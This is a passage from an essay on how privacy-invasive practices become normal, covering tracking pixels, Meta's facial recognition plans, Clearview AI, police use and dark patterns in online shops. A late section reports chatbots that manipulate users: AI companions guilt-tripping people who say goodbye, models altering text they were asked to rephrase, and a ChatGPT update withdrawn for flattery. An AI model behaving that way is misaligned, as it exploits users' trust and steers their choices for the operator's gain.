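The delay also gave companies time to build businesses around the practice. In mid-2025, shortly before the Flo trial, the California Senate passed SB 690, a bill to exempt tracking technologies from the wiretap law when companies use them for "a commercial business purpose". Lawyers who defend companies called the bill a needed update to a law that invited abusive lawsuits. Consumer groups objected that the bill would leave technology companies unaccountable.

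### The case record for tracking pixels

1. Default: the browser or app sends the report unless someone has taken steps to block it. In 1999 Smith's best advice was to turn off cookies, and even then users had to delete the existing ones by hand.

2. Visibility: very low, by design. Finding a web bug in 1999 meant reading a page's code. Flo's users could not see their answers going to Meta.

3. Dependence: advertising networks and email marketers were using web bugs by 1999. By 2025 the Meta Pixel alone was on 16% of websites.

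4. Timing: California's wiretap law came decades before the practice, but lawyers did not turn it against online trackers until around 2021, when pixels were already widespread.

5. Enforcement: in the early 2000s the FTC could act against a site that broke its own privacy promises, but had little power over tracking as such. California's law gives people a private right of action, meaning that they can sue without waiting for a regulator. Flo's users have used it to win a verdict against Meta, though by August 2026 the court had not yet fixed the damages.

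6. Retreat: Flo stopped sharing the data in early 2019. Donato found that the users had evidence capable of showing that Meta and Google tried to keep collecting it after Flo set out to remove their code. Across the web, the industry changed the name and kept the practice.

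## Facial recognition: withdrawals and returns

Companies have used tracking pixels continuously since the 1990s, but the use of facial recognition has been less steady. Facebook and several American governments gave up some uses of it after protests, and some of them later returned to it or prepared to. Whether a return matters depends on the use, and people often treat unlocking a phone, checking an identity and identifying a stranger as the same thing.

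### Unlocking, verification and identification

Each case involves the same underlying technique. Software finds a face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers, called a faceprint or template. Faceprints of the same person should be similar, so the software reports a match when the difference between two faceprints falls below a threshold.

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photo in the passport. Face unlock on a phone is also verification, using a face that the owner enrolled themselves. Identification compares one face with many stored faceprints to find out who the person is. That person may not have claimed an identity and may not know about the search.

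Identification is also more prone to error. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A phone that makes one comparison will almost never let a stranger in. If the comparisons are independent, a search through a million other people will produce at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more of the people the search was meant to find.

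Face unlock could make people more willing to accept facial identification, because it gets them used to having their faces scanned. Phone sales also pay for better cameras and software. But people can accept face unlock and still reject identification, as San Francisco did. In May 2019 it became the first American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban as written also covered city employees' iPhones, which unlocked with a face, so that December the city amended it to allow the phones but kept the ban on identification.

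The boundary between verifying and identifying people is harder to see at airports. At some American boarding gates, a camera compares each passenger with photos of everyone booked on the flight, so passengers don't have to show a document. This is identification within a small group, although it feels like a passport check. Supporters point to shorter queues. Delta Air Lines' own estimate, which covers only boarding, is that it saved two seconds per passenger, or about nine minutes on a large aircraft.

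People may also use biometric products without approving of them. Paik, Mays and Katz raised this possibility in the title of their 2022 study of privacy and biometric technology, *Invasive Yet Inevitable?* As with cookies, use alone is weak evidence of approval.

### Facebook's photo tagging

In late 2010, Facebook began suggesting names for the people in users' photos. Its software compared each face in a new photo with faceprints of the uploader's friends. The feature, Tag Suggestions, was on by default.

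Illinois already had a law that applied, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Passed in 2008, it requires a private company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects a faceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. According to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), a law firm filed a class action against Facebook on 21 April 2015 for Illinois users and non-users. The plaintiffs claimed that Facebook had collected biometric data without notice or consent, as Montgomery describes in *Facebook and the Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation*. The case went to Judge James Donato, who later presided over the Flo trial. Facebook settled for $650 million, and the settlement received final approval in February 2021.

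In November 2021 Facebook shut the system down and said it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the company stopped only after it faced legal and financial consequences.

The lawsuit probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. BIPA allows facial recognition with consent, and Facebook had started asking users to opt in two years before the shutdown. By its own count, more than a third of its daily users had opted in. Facebook therefore gave up a feature that many people wanted and that it could have kept offering with proper consent.

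Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, has since paid much more. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a filing in a different case against Meta, lists a $68.5 million settlement over Instagram in 2023 and a $1.4 billion settlement with Texas in 2024, then the largest privacy settlement that any state had obtained. With the Illinois case, the total is about $2.1 billion. More than two-thirds of that came after the shutdown, so those later settlements cannot have caused the decision, but they show what a return might cost Meta.

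Meta did not give up facial recognition altogether when it closed the tagging system. It said the technology could still be useful for purposes such as recovering a locked account. In October 2024 it began testing video selfies for account recovery, a form of verification, and face matching to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures.

### How Meta planned to launch NameTag

Meta had also considered facial recognition for its first camera-equipped Ray-Ban glasses in 2021. It dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). In 2024 two Harvard students showed that outsiders could add it by sending images from Meta's glasses to face search engines such as PimEyes, which look for the same face elsewhere on the web.

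In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was working on a smart-glasses feature called Name Tag, which would identify people in view and tell the wearer about them through Meta's AI assistant. The newspaper had seen an internal memo that proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other concerns. *Meta Reportedly Eyeing Facial Recognition for Smart Glasses* (Carey, 2026) dates the memo to May 2025. Meta planned to introduce the feature at a conference for blind people before offering it to everyone.

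Companies rarely leave such direct evidence of how they think about objections. Meta's planners expected opposition to facial recognition and looked for a time when it would be weak, rather than assuming that the public had come to accept the technology.

Critics responded quickly. On the day of the *Times* report, the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state enforcers to block the feature. In March, three US senators sent Meta a letter demanding details (Senator Markey's office, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology*, 2026). More than 70 organisations warned Meta of the danger to immigrants, protesters, abuse victims and others who rely on being anonymous in public, according to an article quoted in EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026). On 20 May, the Texas attorney general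 opened an investigation into the glasses (Digital Policy Alert, *Texas Attorney General investigation into Meta over alleged violations of privacy protections*, 2026).

### What WIRED found in the app

By then much of the software was already on people's phones. In early June 2026 *WIRED* examined the Meta AI app, which the glasses need, and found the unreleased feature in its code. According to Horne's (2026) summary of the findings, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, Meta had added core components as early as January, including one AI model to detect faces, another to crop them, and a third to turn them into faceprints to compare with those stored on the phone. The wearer would get an alert when the system recognised someone. By May the app's text called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met".

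EFF confirmed that the code was there. It found that the system would convert every new face in view into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers and compare it with the wearer's collection. Consumers could not switch the feature on, but another researcher connected a phone to a computer, added a face to the app's database by hand, and found that the glasses then detected that face.

Many reports mentioned 50 million phones. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, but Meta sold only about 9 million pairs of glasses from 2023 to 2025, based on sales figures in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026). Most people who downloaded the app probably had no glasses to use with the feature.

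Meta's spokesperson Ryan Daniels called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said nothing had shipped to consumers and Meta had made no final decision. The company added that it was not building a central database of faces. These statements can all be true of a feature that is switched off, but they leave out how far the work had gone. Meta had publicly said it was still "thinking through" facial recognition while it was sending the components to users' phones.

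An update on 5 June removed the models, the alerts and the database code, less than 48 hours after the story appeared. Meta denied that the timing was related (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). That is hard to believe, because the code had been in place for five months. Meta would not tell *WIRED* whether it planned to bring NameTag back or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

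Meta removed NameTag quickly partly because it had little to lose. No customer had used the feature, no business depended on it, and Meta could delete the code from the app while keeping its own copy. By contrast, Facebook shut down its tagging more than six years after the first BIPA complaint.

### After the removal

A month later Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring the idea. He explained that blind people's most frequent request was to know who was in the room with them, meaning people they already knew, and that a group working with veterans who had brain injuries had asked for a way to help the veterans remember who they were talking to (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

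Blind people have a real need for facial recognition. Some already use it in other apps, and even the senators who wrote to Meta acknowledged the possible benefit. But Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that Meta used accessibility as cover for a much broader product. She describes reported plans to recognise either people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms or anyone with a public account there. She also cites the American Foundation for the Blind, which considers the glasses useful to disabled people "only by coincidence". Blind passers-by cannot see the small light that shows when the glasses are recording.

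Limiting the feature to people the wearer knows would meet the request Bosworth described and prevent the worst use, which is identifying strangers. But the glasses would still scan strangers, because they have to convert each face to data and compare it with the wearer's list to determine whether it is familiar. The version *WIRED* found also stored unrecognised faces on the phone. A narrower design would have to delete those faces immediately, and bystanders would have no way to check that it did.

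In July Meta also said that the glasses' camera would shut off if someone had tampered with the recording light. But in the same week the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, and that executives had discussed leaving the light off during recording. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, notes that those plans could change and that neither Meta nor the user would keep the raw recordings. In September Meta added glasses without a camera (Holloway, 2026, *Meta unveils camera-free smart glasses as privacy pressure builds*), but it kept selling the ones with cameras.

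The dispute has also returned to court. A lawsuit reported in September accuses Meta of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photos for the glasses' recognition system (Kimery, 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*). In what appears to be the same case, Meta has asked an Illinois judge to dismiss claims that it used people's facial data to train AI. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their photos, and that BIPA exempts it because it has a financial services subsidiary (Law360, *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*). If the second argument succeeds, the law that cost Facebook $650 million may no longer apply to the company.

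BIPA may protect bystanders less than users. A federal appeals court ruled against people without Facebook accounts whose faces had appeared in other people's photos, holding that the "face signatures" Facebook had computed were not biometric identifiers under the law, as Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users* explains. NameTag's faceprints might count as biometric identifiers, because they were meant to recognise the same person again. Outside Illinois, only Texas and Washington have standalone biometric privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026). Google and Apple are also planning AI glasses.

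### Clearview AI

While Facebook was limiting its own use of facial recognition, Clearview AI, a New York start-up, was copying photos from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other web pages to help police identify people. An officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, and Clearview returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from, which often give a name.

Few people outside law enforcement had heard of Clearview until Kashmir Hill described it in *The New York Times* in January 2020. At the time, the company claimed to have about three billion images and said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. Platforms told it to stop copying their photos, and people sued, but it kept collecting images. By its own count, it had 30 billion in 2023 and more than 50 billion a year later, though one person can appear in many of these images.

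Legal action did limit who could use Clearview's database. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the company under BIPA, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to give access to most private businesses in the United States, or to Illinois police for five years. Police elsewhere could still buy access. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview, but it has no office in the European Union and disputed their authority.

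### Moratoria, bans and reversals

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced limits on their facial recognition products within a few days of each other. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law regulated it.

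These promises did little to limit supply, because police could still buy facial recognition from Clearview and other specialist companies that had made no such promise. IBM's promise was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company won a British government contract for a biometric system that would include face matching, and said this was consistent with its 2020 position because the system was not for mass surveillance.

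City and state restrictions were binding, but some did not last. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022 after a rise in killings. In 2021, Virginia stopped local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, but a law passed the next year permitted it under conditions. City bans are also hard to enforce when police in nearby towns still have the software. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

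The United States still has no federal law that specifically limits police use of facial recognition. By the end of 2024, more than a dozen states had set some limits, such as requiring a warrant or forbidding an arrest based on a match alone. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a phone app on the street to identify people from photos taken on the spot. In their letter to Meta, the senators warned that its glasses could normalise mass surveillance while the government was using similar tools against protesters.

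Police use of live facial recognition in the United Kingdom expanded after a court defeat. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its rules and resumed using it. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated law. In January 2026, before any such law existed, it announced that the number of camera vans for police in England and Wales would rise from 10 to 50.

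The European Union regulated facial recognition earlier in its spread. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims, prevent a serious and imminent threat or locate suspects in listed crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use those exceptions. Police may still use facial recognition on recorded footage, under looser conditions. The act also bans building face databases by copying images indiscriminately from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database.

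### The evidence for police use

Supporters can point to Clearview's use in serious criminal cases. In 2019 an American federal agent used it to identify a man who appeared in images of child sexual abuse. The match came from someone else's photo, taken at a fitness event with him in the background. No ordinary database would have contained that picture. This also troubles critics, because Clearview's database includes people who appear in the background of photos they did not post.

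London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, after scanning more than three million faces, or about one arrest for every 3,300 faces. The force counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. Ten is too few to estimate an error rate for each group, but the imbalance is consistent with the concern that errors affect some groups more than others. The arrest figure does not show how many of those people officers would have found by other means, or how many were convicted.

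Even a few errors can do serious harm. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after software matched his driving licence photo to a blurred image from a shop camera. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. His case supports strict rules on what police do after a match more than it supports a complete ban. The argument for a ban rests more on the objection that even accurate identification would end anonymity in public.

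### The case record for consumer products

1. Default: Facebook created faceprints automatically until it moved to opt-in in 2019. NameTag was off, but its code reached phones without users asking for it, and a bystander would have had no setting to change.

2. Visibility: moderate for tagging, because users saw the suggested names. It was very low for NameTag until *WIRED* examined the app.

3. Dependence: low. Tagging was popular, but Facebook could run without it. Nobody depended on NameTag in June 2026, although blind users might come to depend on a released version.

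4. Timing: BIPA came two years before Facebook's tagging and long before the glasses.

5. Enforcement: strong in Illinois, where people can sue, and in Texas, where the attorney general won $1.4 billion. Most states have no comparable law.

6. Retreat: Facebook ended tagging in November 2021. Meta removed the NameTag code on 5 June 2026 but confirmed in July that it was still exploring the feature.

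### The case record for police use

1. Default: anyone with a photo online may be in Clearview's database, and anyone who walks past a live camera is scanned.

2. Visibility: low for searches of stored photos, which suspects may never hear about. British police usually announce live cameras and put up signs.

3. Dependence: hundreds of American agencies were using Clearview by January 2020. British forces have since built regular operations around live cameras.

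4. Timing: most American rules came after police had started using the technology. The EU's ban took effect in 2025, before live identification had become routine in most member states.

5. Enforcement: BIPA does not cover government agencies, so it reaches the companies that supply the police but not the police themselves. Courts can impose conditions, as in South Wales and Detroit. European regulators have fined Clearview without stopping it.

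6. Retreat: Amazon has kept its suspension, and San Francisco its ban. New Orleans and Virginia reversed theirs within two years, South Wales Police resumed under new rules, and Clearview gave up most private customers while its database grew.

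## How dark patterns spread and became unlawful

A dark pattern is an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. A company can arrive at one by testing small changes and keeping whatever sells best, which can take much less planning than Meta put into timing the launch of facial recognition on its glasses. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. One example he named is "confirmshaming", in which the button for refusing an offer is labeled something like "No thanks, I hate saving money". Other dark patterns slip an extra item into the shopping basket, or let people subscribe online but make them phone to cancel.

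### The border with ordinary persuasion

All selling tries to influence people, so the definition of a dark pattern needs a limit. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) uses the test of whether people might have decided differently if they had known all the facts and been able to choose the alternatives. This settles clear cases, such as a timer that gives people a false belief by restarting when it reaches zero, or a pre-ticked box for insurance that relies on people not noticing it.

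Two common designs are harder to judge. A shop may count down the time left to order with free delivery. If the deadline is real, customers need to know about it, but the countdown also hurries them. A shop may also say that only three of an item remain. This can be true and useful, yet the shoe retailer 6pm.com displayed such messages for nearly all its products. When an item sold out, the site told visitors "You just missed it", even if the item had been out of stock for days.

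Researchers also disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be intentional. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) limits the term to interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. *Playing Games with My Heart*, a 2026 evaluation of AI companion apps, uses a definition covering any interface that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. The broader definition is more useful for explaining how dark patterns spread, since a team can produce a dark pattern without anybody intending to deceive.

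### How testing selects a dark pattern

Companies often use A/B testing, in which they show two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and compare the results. For example, a shop might test two versions of a checkout page that offers a paid membership.

1. Version A has "Join" and "No thanks" buttons of the same size. Of 100,000 visitors, 2,000 join, or 2%.
2. Version B turns "No thanks" into a small grey link. Of another 100,000 visitors, 2,300 join, or 2.3%. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large, so the team keeps version B.
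3. The team tests another change against version B, and so on. If five changes, including the first, each raise sign-ups by 15%, the rate reaches 2% × 1.15^5, or about 4%.

The team has doubled its sign-ups by doing what most companies would consider good practice. But the test counts everyone who joined, including people who joined by mistake. If 200 of the 300 extra members in the second step had missed the grey link, the result would look the same. The team could check by counting early cancellations, but that check fails if cancelling is difficult.

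The same arithmetic makes the design hard to abandon, even though no one ever argued for it. Going back to version A would cut new members from about 4,020 to 2,000 per 100,000 visitors, and whoever proposed it would have to defend the loss.

Shops can buy these designs instead of running the tests themselves. Mathur and colleagues found 22 companies that supplied shops with "activity notifications", messages such as "Jane from Washington just bought this". Code from these companies was on 1,066 of the 11,286 shopping sites in the study. Many of the suppliers also offered countdown timers or low-stock messages. Most did not advertise deception, but one had a page called "Fake it till you make it" about creating fake orders, and another promoted its software's ability to create them. A shop owner who installed such a tool might never learn whether its messages were true.

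### What the 2019 crawl found

To find out how common dark patterns were, Mathur and colleagues built software to simulate shopping. It opened about 53,000 product pages, chose options such as size and colour, added items to the basket and went towards the checkout without paying, saving the text on each page. The researchers grouped similar pieces of text and read through the groups for dark patterns. The software also revisited some sites every four hours for five days so that they could check whether timers and stock levels were genuine.

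"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, about 11% of those it examined. Popular sites were more likely to have them. This fits the explanation that dark patterns spread through testing, because a site needs many visitors to measure small differences, but popular sites may also have bigger marketing departments.

The 11% figure includes designs whose status as dark patterns is disputed. Low-stock messages were the most common type, with 632 instances, but the researchers could show deception in only 17. Countdown timers came next, with 393 instances, of which 157 were deceptive. Overall, 183 sites, or 1.6% of the sample, used demonstrably deceptive patterns. A count limited to deception would therefore be about a seventh as large as one that also included pressure.

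Both figures are probably too low. The software analysed text, so it missed most tricks that rely on colour or size. The researchers also excluded messages generated by a shop's own server, because they could not check them. The software never bought anything, so it could not test cancellation. The study identified only 31 sites that made cancelling hard, mostly from their written terms, although difficult cancellation later became a main target of American regulators.

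### Whether dark patterns work, and whether people mind

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the effect on representative samples of American adults. In their first experiment, they told participants they had been signed up for an identity theft protection plan with a monthly fee after an initial free period. Participants, who believed the offer was real, could accept or decline it.

The control group saw plain buttons for accepting and declining. A second group saw a mild dark pattern that recommended accepting, offered "Other options" in place of a button to decline, and asked people for a reason if they still refused. A third group saw an aggressive version that also made them wait through screens about identity theft and answer a confusing final question. In the control group, 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group.

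The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one did not, even though it more than doubled acceptance. A company that tracks complaints as well as sales might therefore settle on mild dark patterns, which would draw little objection. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version, so the people it affects most may not be the ones best able to complain.

The second experiment tested techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Messages urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance, yet countdown timers were among the most common patterns in the 2019 crawl. This weakens the testing explanation, because careful testing should have removed timers if they don't work. Timers may work better for a discounted mattress than for identity protection, or shops may install them because their supplier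 offers them and their competitors have them. Testing probably explains the use of dark patterns by large companies better than their use by small shops that buy ready-made tools.

### The cases against Epic Games and Amazon

Deceiving customers was already illegal in the United States and the European Union when Brignull named dark patterns. Regulators later began to treat a screen's design as deceptive in itself, even when the necessary information appeared somewhere on it.

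In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds to settle such a case with the FTC. The FTC said that players could buy an item by pressing a single button, and that the confusing layout led some to do so while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview the item. It also alleged that Epic had ignored more than a million complaints about unwanted charges and had used internal testing to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find. Epic gave a fairly accurate description of normalization ending when it replied that the law had not changed but its application had, and that long-standing industry practices were no longer enough.

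The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a page that interrupted shoppers on their way to checkout. A large orange button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled them in Prime, while a much less noticeable link let them decline. Leaving took more effort, because the cancellation process required four pages and six clicks. Amazon called this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

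The complaint alleges that Amazon had known for years that people were joining by accident. At a meeting in June 2019, a senior executive allegedly told staff not to fix the problem unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. In December 2020 executives allegedly reversed changes that would have prevented some accidental sign-ups. According to an internal memo, clearer enrolment would cause a "shock" to business performance. Amazon judged the Prime department by its number of subscribers, so the department faced the problem in the worked example on a much larger scale. But the team in the example does not know at first that it is misleading people. If the allegations are right, Amazon's executives did know, because some of their own employees had asked them to stop.

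Amazon settled in September 2025, during the first week of the trial. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would cover an estimated 35 million people. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during enrolment, and let people cancel the same way they joined. It admitted no wrongdoing, and Fortune (2025) quoted its statement that the company and its executives "have always followed the law".

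The payment was the largest civil penalty ever for breaking an FTC rule, but it was small relative to Amazon's subscription income. Subscriptions brought in over $12 billion between April and June 2025, according to California Insider, so $2.5 billion equals about 19 days of that income. Amazon also said the settlement required largely the same designs it had used for several years. If so, the FTC's case mattered more than the settlement, because the agency says Amazon simplified cancellation for at least some members shortly before the lawsuit, under pressure from the investigation.

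The FTC's settlement with Amazon came more than four years after EPIC and other groups had highlighted the same designs, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices Identified Years Ago* (2025).

### The American cancellation rule

When the FTC sues one company at a time, other companies have to guess what the law requires. So in October 2024 it finalised a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. Public Citizen's *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices* recounts that business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, sued. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, just before its main provisions were due to take effect.

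The court ruled that the FTC had skipped a legally required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. It did not decide that companies may make cancelling difficult. In February 2026 the FTC formally restored the earlier rule from 1973, which applies only to plans, such as book-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses.

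The FTC started again in March 2026, but with no draft text. Regulatory Oversight (2026) notes that the agency asked whether a new rule was needed at all. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), the 2010 law behind the Amazon case, still requires clear terms, consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. States have their own laws on automatic renewal, and Bode (2026) reports in *click to cancel* that New York City introduced click-to-cancel rules in July 2026. The norm that leaving should be as easy as joining has survived in court settlements and local law, but without a general federal rule.

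### European rules

The EU has prohibited unfair and misleading sales practices since 2005, including false claims that an offer will end soon. Its Digital Services Act added a specific ban on manipulative interfaces, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. The ban covers marketplaces and social networks but not shops that sell only their own goods. It also excludes practices that consumer and data protection laws already cover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the act, partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled users about whose identity X had verified.

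On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would ban dark patterns, including false claims that a product has almost sold out, and the package could bring fines of up to 6% of global turnover for cross-border abuses (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). Companies would also have to let users switch off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

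False scarcity was already unlawful, so the proposal suggests that the old prohibition was not enough. Each member state had written the 2005 directive into its own law, whereas the new act would apply directly in all of them. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sees enforcement as the real reason for that change. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the text may change.

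### Whether dark patterns became less common

Nobody has repeated the 2019 crawl in a way that would show a trend. In 2024 the FTC and consumer authorities in other countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. They found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% and more than one on 67%, figures that *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) also cites. The first figure is about seven times the share found in 2019, but it doesn't show that dark patterns became that much more common, because the authorities chose subscription sellers, looked at the screens themselves and counted visual tricks that the crawl had missed.

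More recent studies cover narrower areas. For *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), researchers had an AI agent ask data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for a copy of the data they held. They checked 100 brokers by hand and sent the agent to another 356. Dark patterns were widespread, most often as obstacles built into the request process. The agent missed some patterns that people had found, so its counts are probably too low.

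The best evidence of change after enforcement comes from cookie consent banners. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) examined about 14,000 popular sites and found no banners that offered only an "accept" button, a design that had led to large fines, but it did find newer manipulative designs. Amazon likewise changed a particular design after a regulator named it. There is no good evidence that the overall use of dark patterns has fallen.

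### The same techniques in chatbots

A chatbot can manipulate people through its wording, without any buttons. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that warn users about manipulation, gives an example of brand bias. The researchers had a chatbot describe one option warmly in two or three sentences, calling it "a boutique gem", and describe the alternative in one plain sentence. Each sentence might be accurate, and the user would have no other version of the answer to compare with the one they got.

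*DarkBench* (2025) measured such behaviour with 660 prompts and 14 language models from five companies. Other language models judged the answers and found dark patterns in 48% of them. Averages for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The most common pattern, at 79%, was "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text that the user asked it only to rephrase. The rate for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, was 13%.

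Those models are now out of date, and the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out this behaviour, so 48% is not the rate in everyday conversations. The average also includes harmful answers, such as dangerous instructions, which Brignull's original list did not cover. The differences between models are more informative because they suggest developers have some control over the result.

AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, have a more direct reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The companion answered roughly 40% of these farewells with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

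People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some kept typing to object. A company that measured only engagement would count those replies as a success, just as a shop counts accidental sign-ups. But the messages also made people more inclined to leave the app and criticise it to others, so a longer test might give the opposite result. One of the apps, the wellbeing-focused Flourish, showed no manipulation.

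The testing problem has already affected a general-purpose chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT after trials in which users seemed to like the new version, then withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. Users could see the flattery and shared examples publicly, which made a quick reversal easier than it would have been if ChatGPT had subtly favored one brand over another.

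The law is less settled for conversations with AI than for checkout pages. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. One unwanted subscription or an extra half hour of chatting might not count as significant harm. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the Digital Fairness Act would adequately protect consumers who deal with AI agents.

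### The case record for dark patterns

1. Default: many dark patterns depend on one. A subscription renews until the customer cancels it, and a pre-ticked box adds a product unless the customer notices.

2. Visibility: mixed. Anyone can see a shaming button or a timer, but a customer cannot easily tell whether the timer is genuine. Some Prime members did not know that they had joined.

3. Dependence: high for subscription businesses. By 2023 Prime fees brought Amazon $25 billion a year, although most of that presumably came from people who wanted the service. By 2019 at least 22 suppliers were selling tools that shops could use to pressure customers.

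4. Timing: general laws against deception came first, and ROSCA dates from 2010, the year Brignull coined the term. The EU's specific ban on manipulative interfaces did not apply to most platforms until 2024.

5. Enforcement: strong but rare in the United States, where Amazon's was only the third ROSCA case to bring the FTC a civil penalty. Platforms can act faster. Shopify, which hosts online shops, temporarily removed a popular tool that had let them display fake sales.

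6. Retreat: Amazon simplified cancellation for at least some members shortly before the FTC sued in 2023, and accepted binding design requirements in September 2025. Other companies have dropped particular designs after fines, while newer ones have appeared.

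## Why people stop objecting

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, a mild dark pattern more than doubled sign-ups without making people angry, so the lack of anger didn't show that people wanted the product. Protest over third-party cookies also faded, and companies can describe such silence as acceptance. Forecasters need to know whether that description is accurate, because some kinds of silence can end within days.

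### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Acclimation means people come to approve of a practice, or stop minding it, because they have lived with it. Resignation means they still object but see no use in saying so. Ignorance means they don't know about the practice or don't realise that it affects them. People can also change their minds because the benefits turn out to be larger than they expected, or the harms smaller.

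All four reasons lead to fewer complaints, and different people can have different reasons. But each reason predicts different answers in a private survey and different behaviour if refusing becomes easy.

| Explanation | What people think in private | When they learn how the practice works | When refusing becomes easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acclimation | They approve or don't mind, even if they gain nothing | Little reaction | Few refuse |
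| Resignation | They still object | Little reaction, because they suspected it | Many refuse |
| Ignorance | They have no view, or a mistaken one | Many object | Many refuse once they know |
| Change of mind | They approve and can name a benefit | Little reaction, unless the benefit proves false | Few refuse while the benefit lasts |

Acclimation and a change of mind are the hardest to separate, since both lead to sincere approval. Comparing people who benefit from a practice with people who are only exposed to it can help separate them. If the neighbours filmed by a doorbell camera come to like it as much as its owner does, exposure is probably responsible. If only the owner likes it, the benefit is a better explanation.

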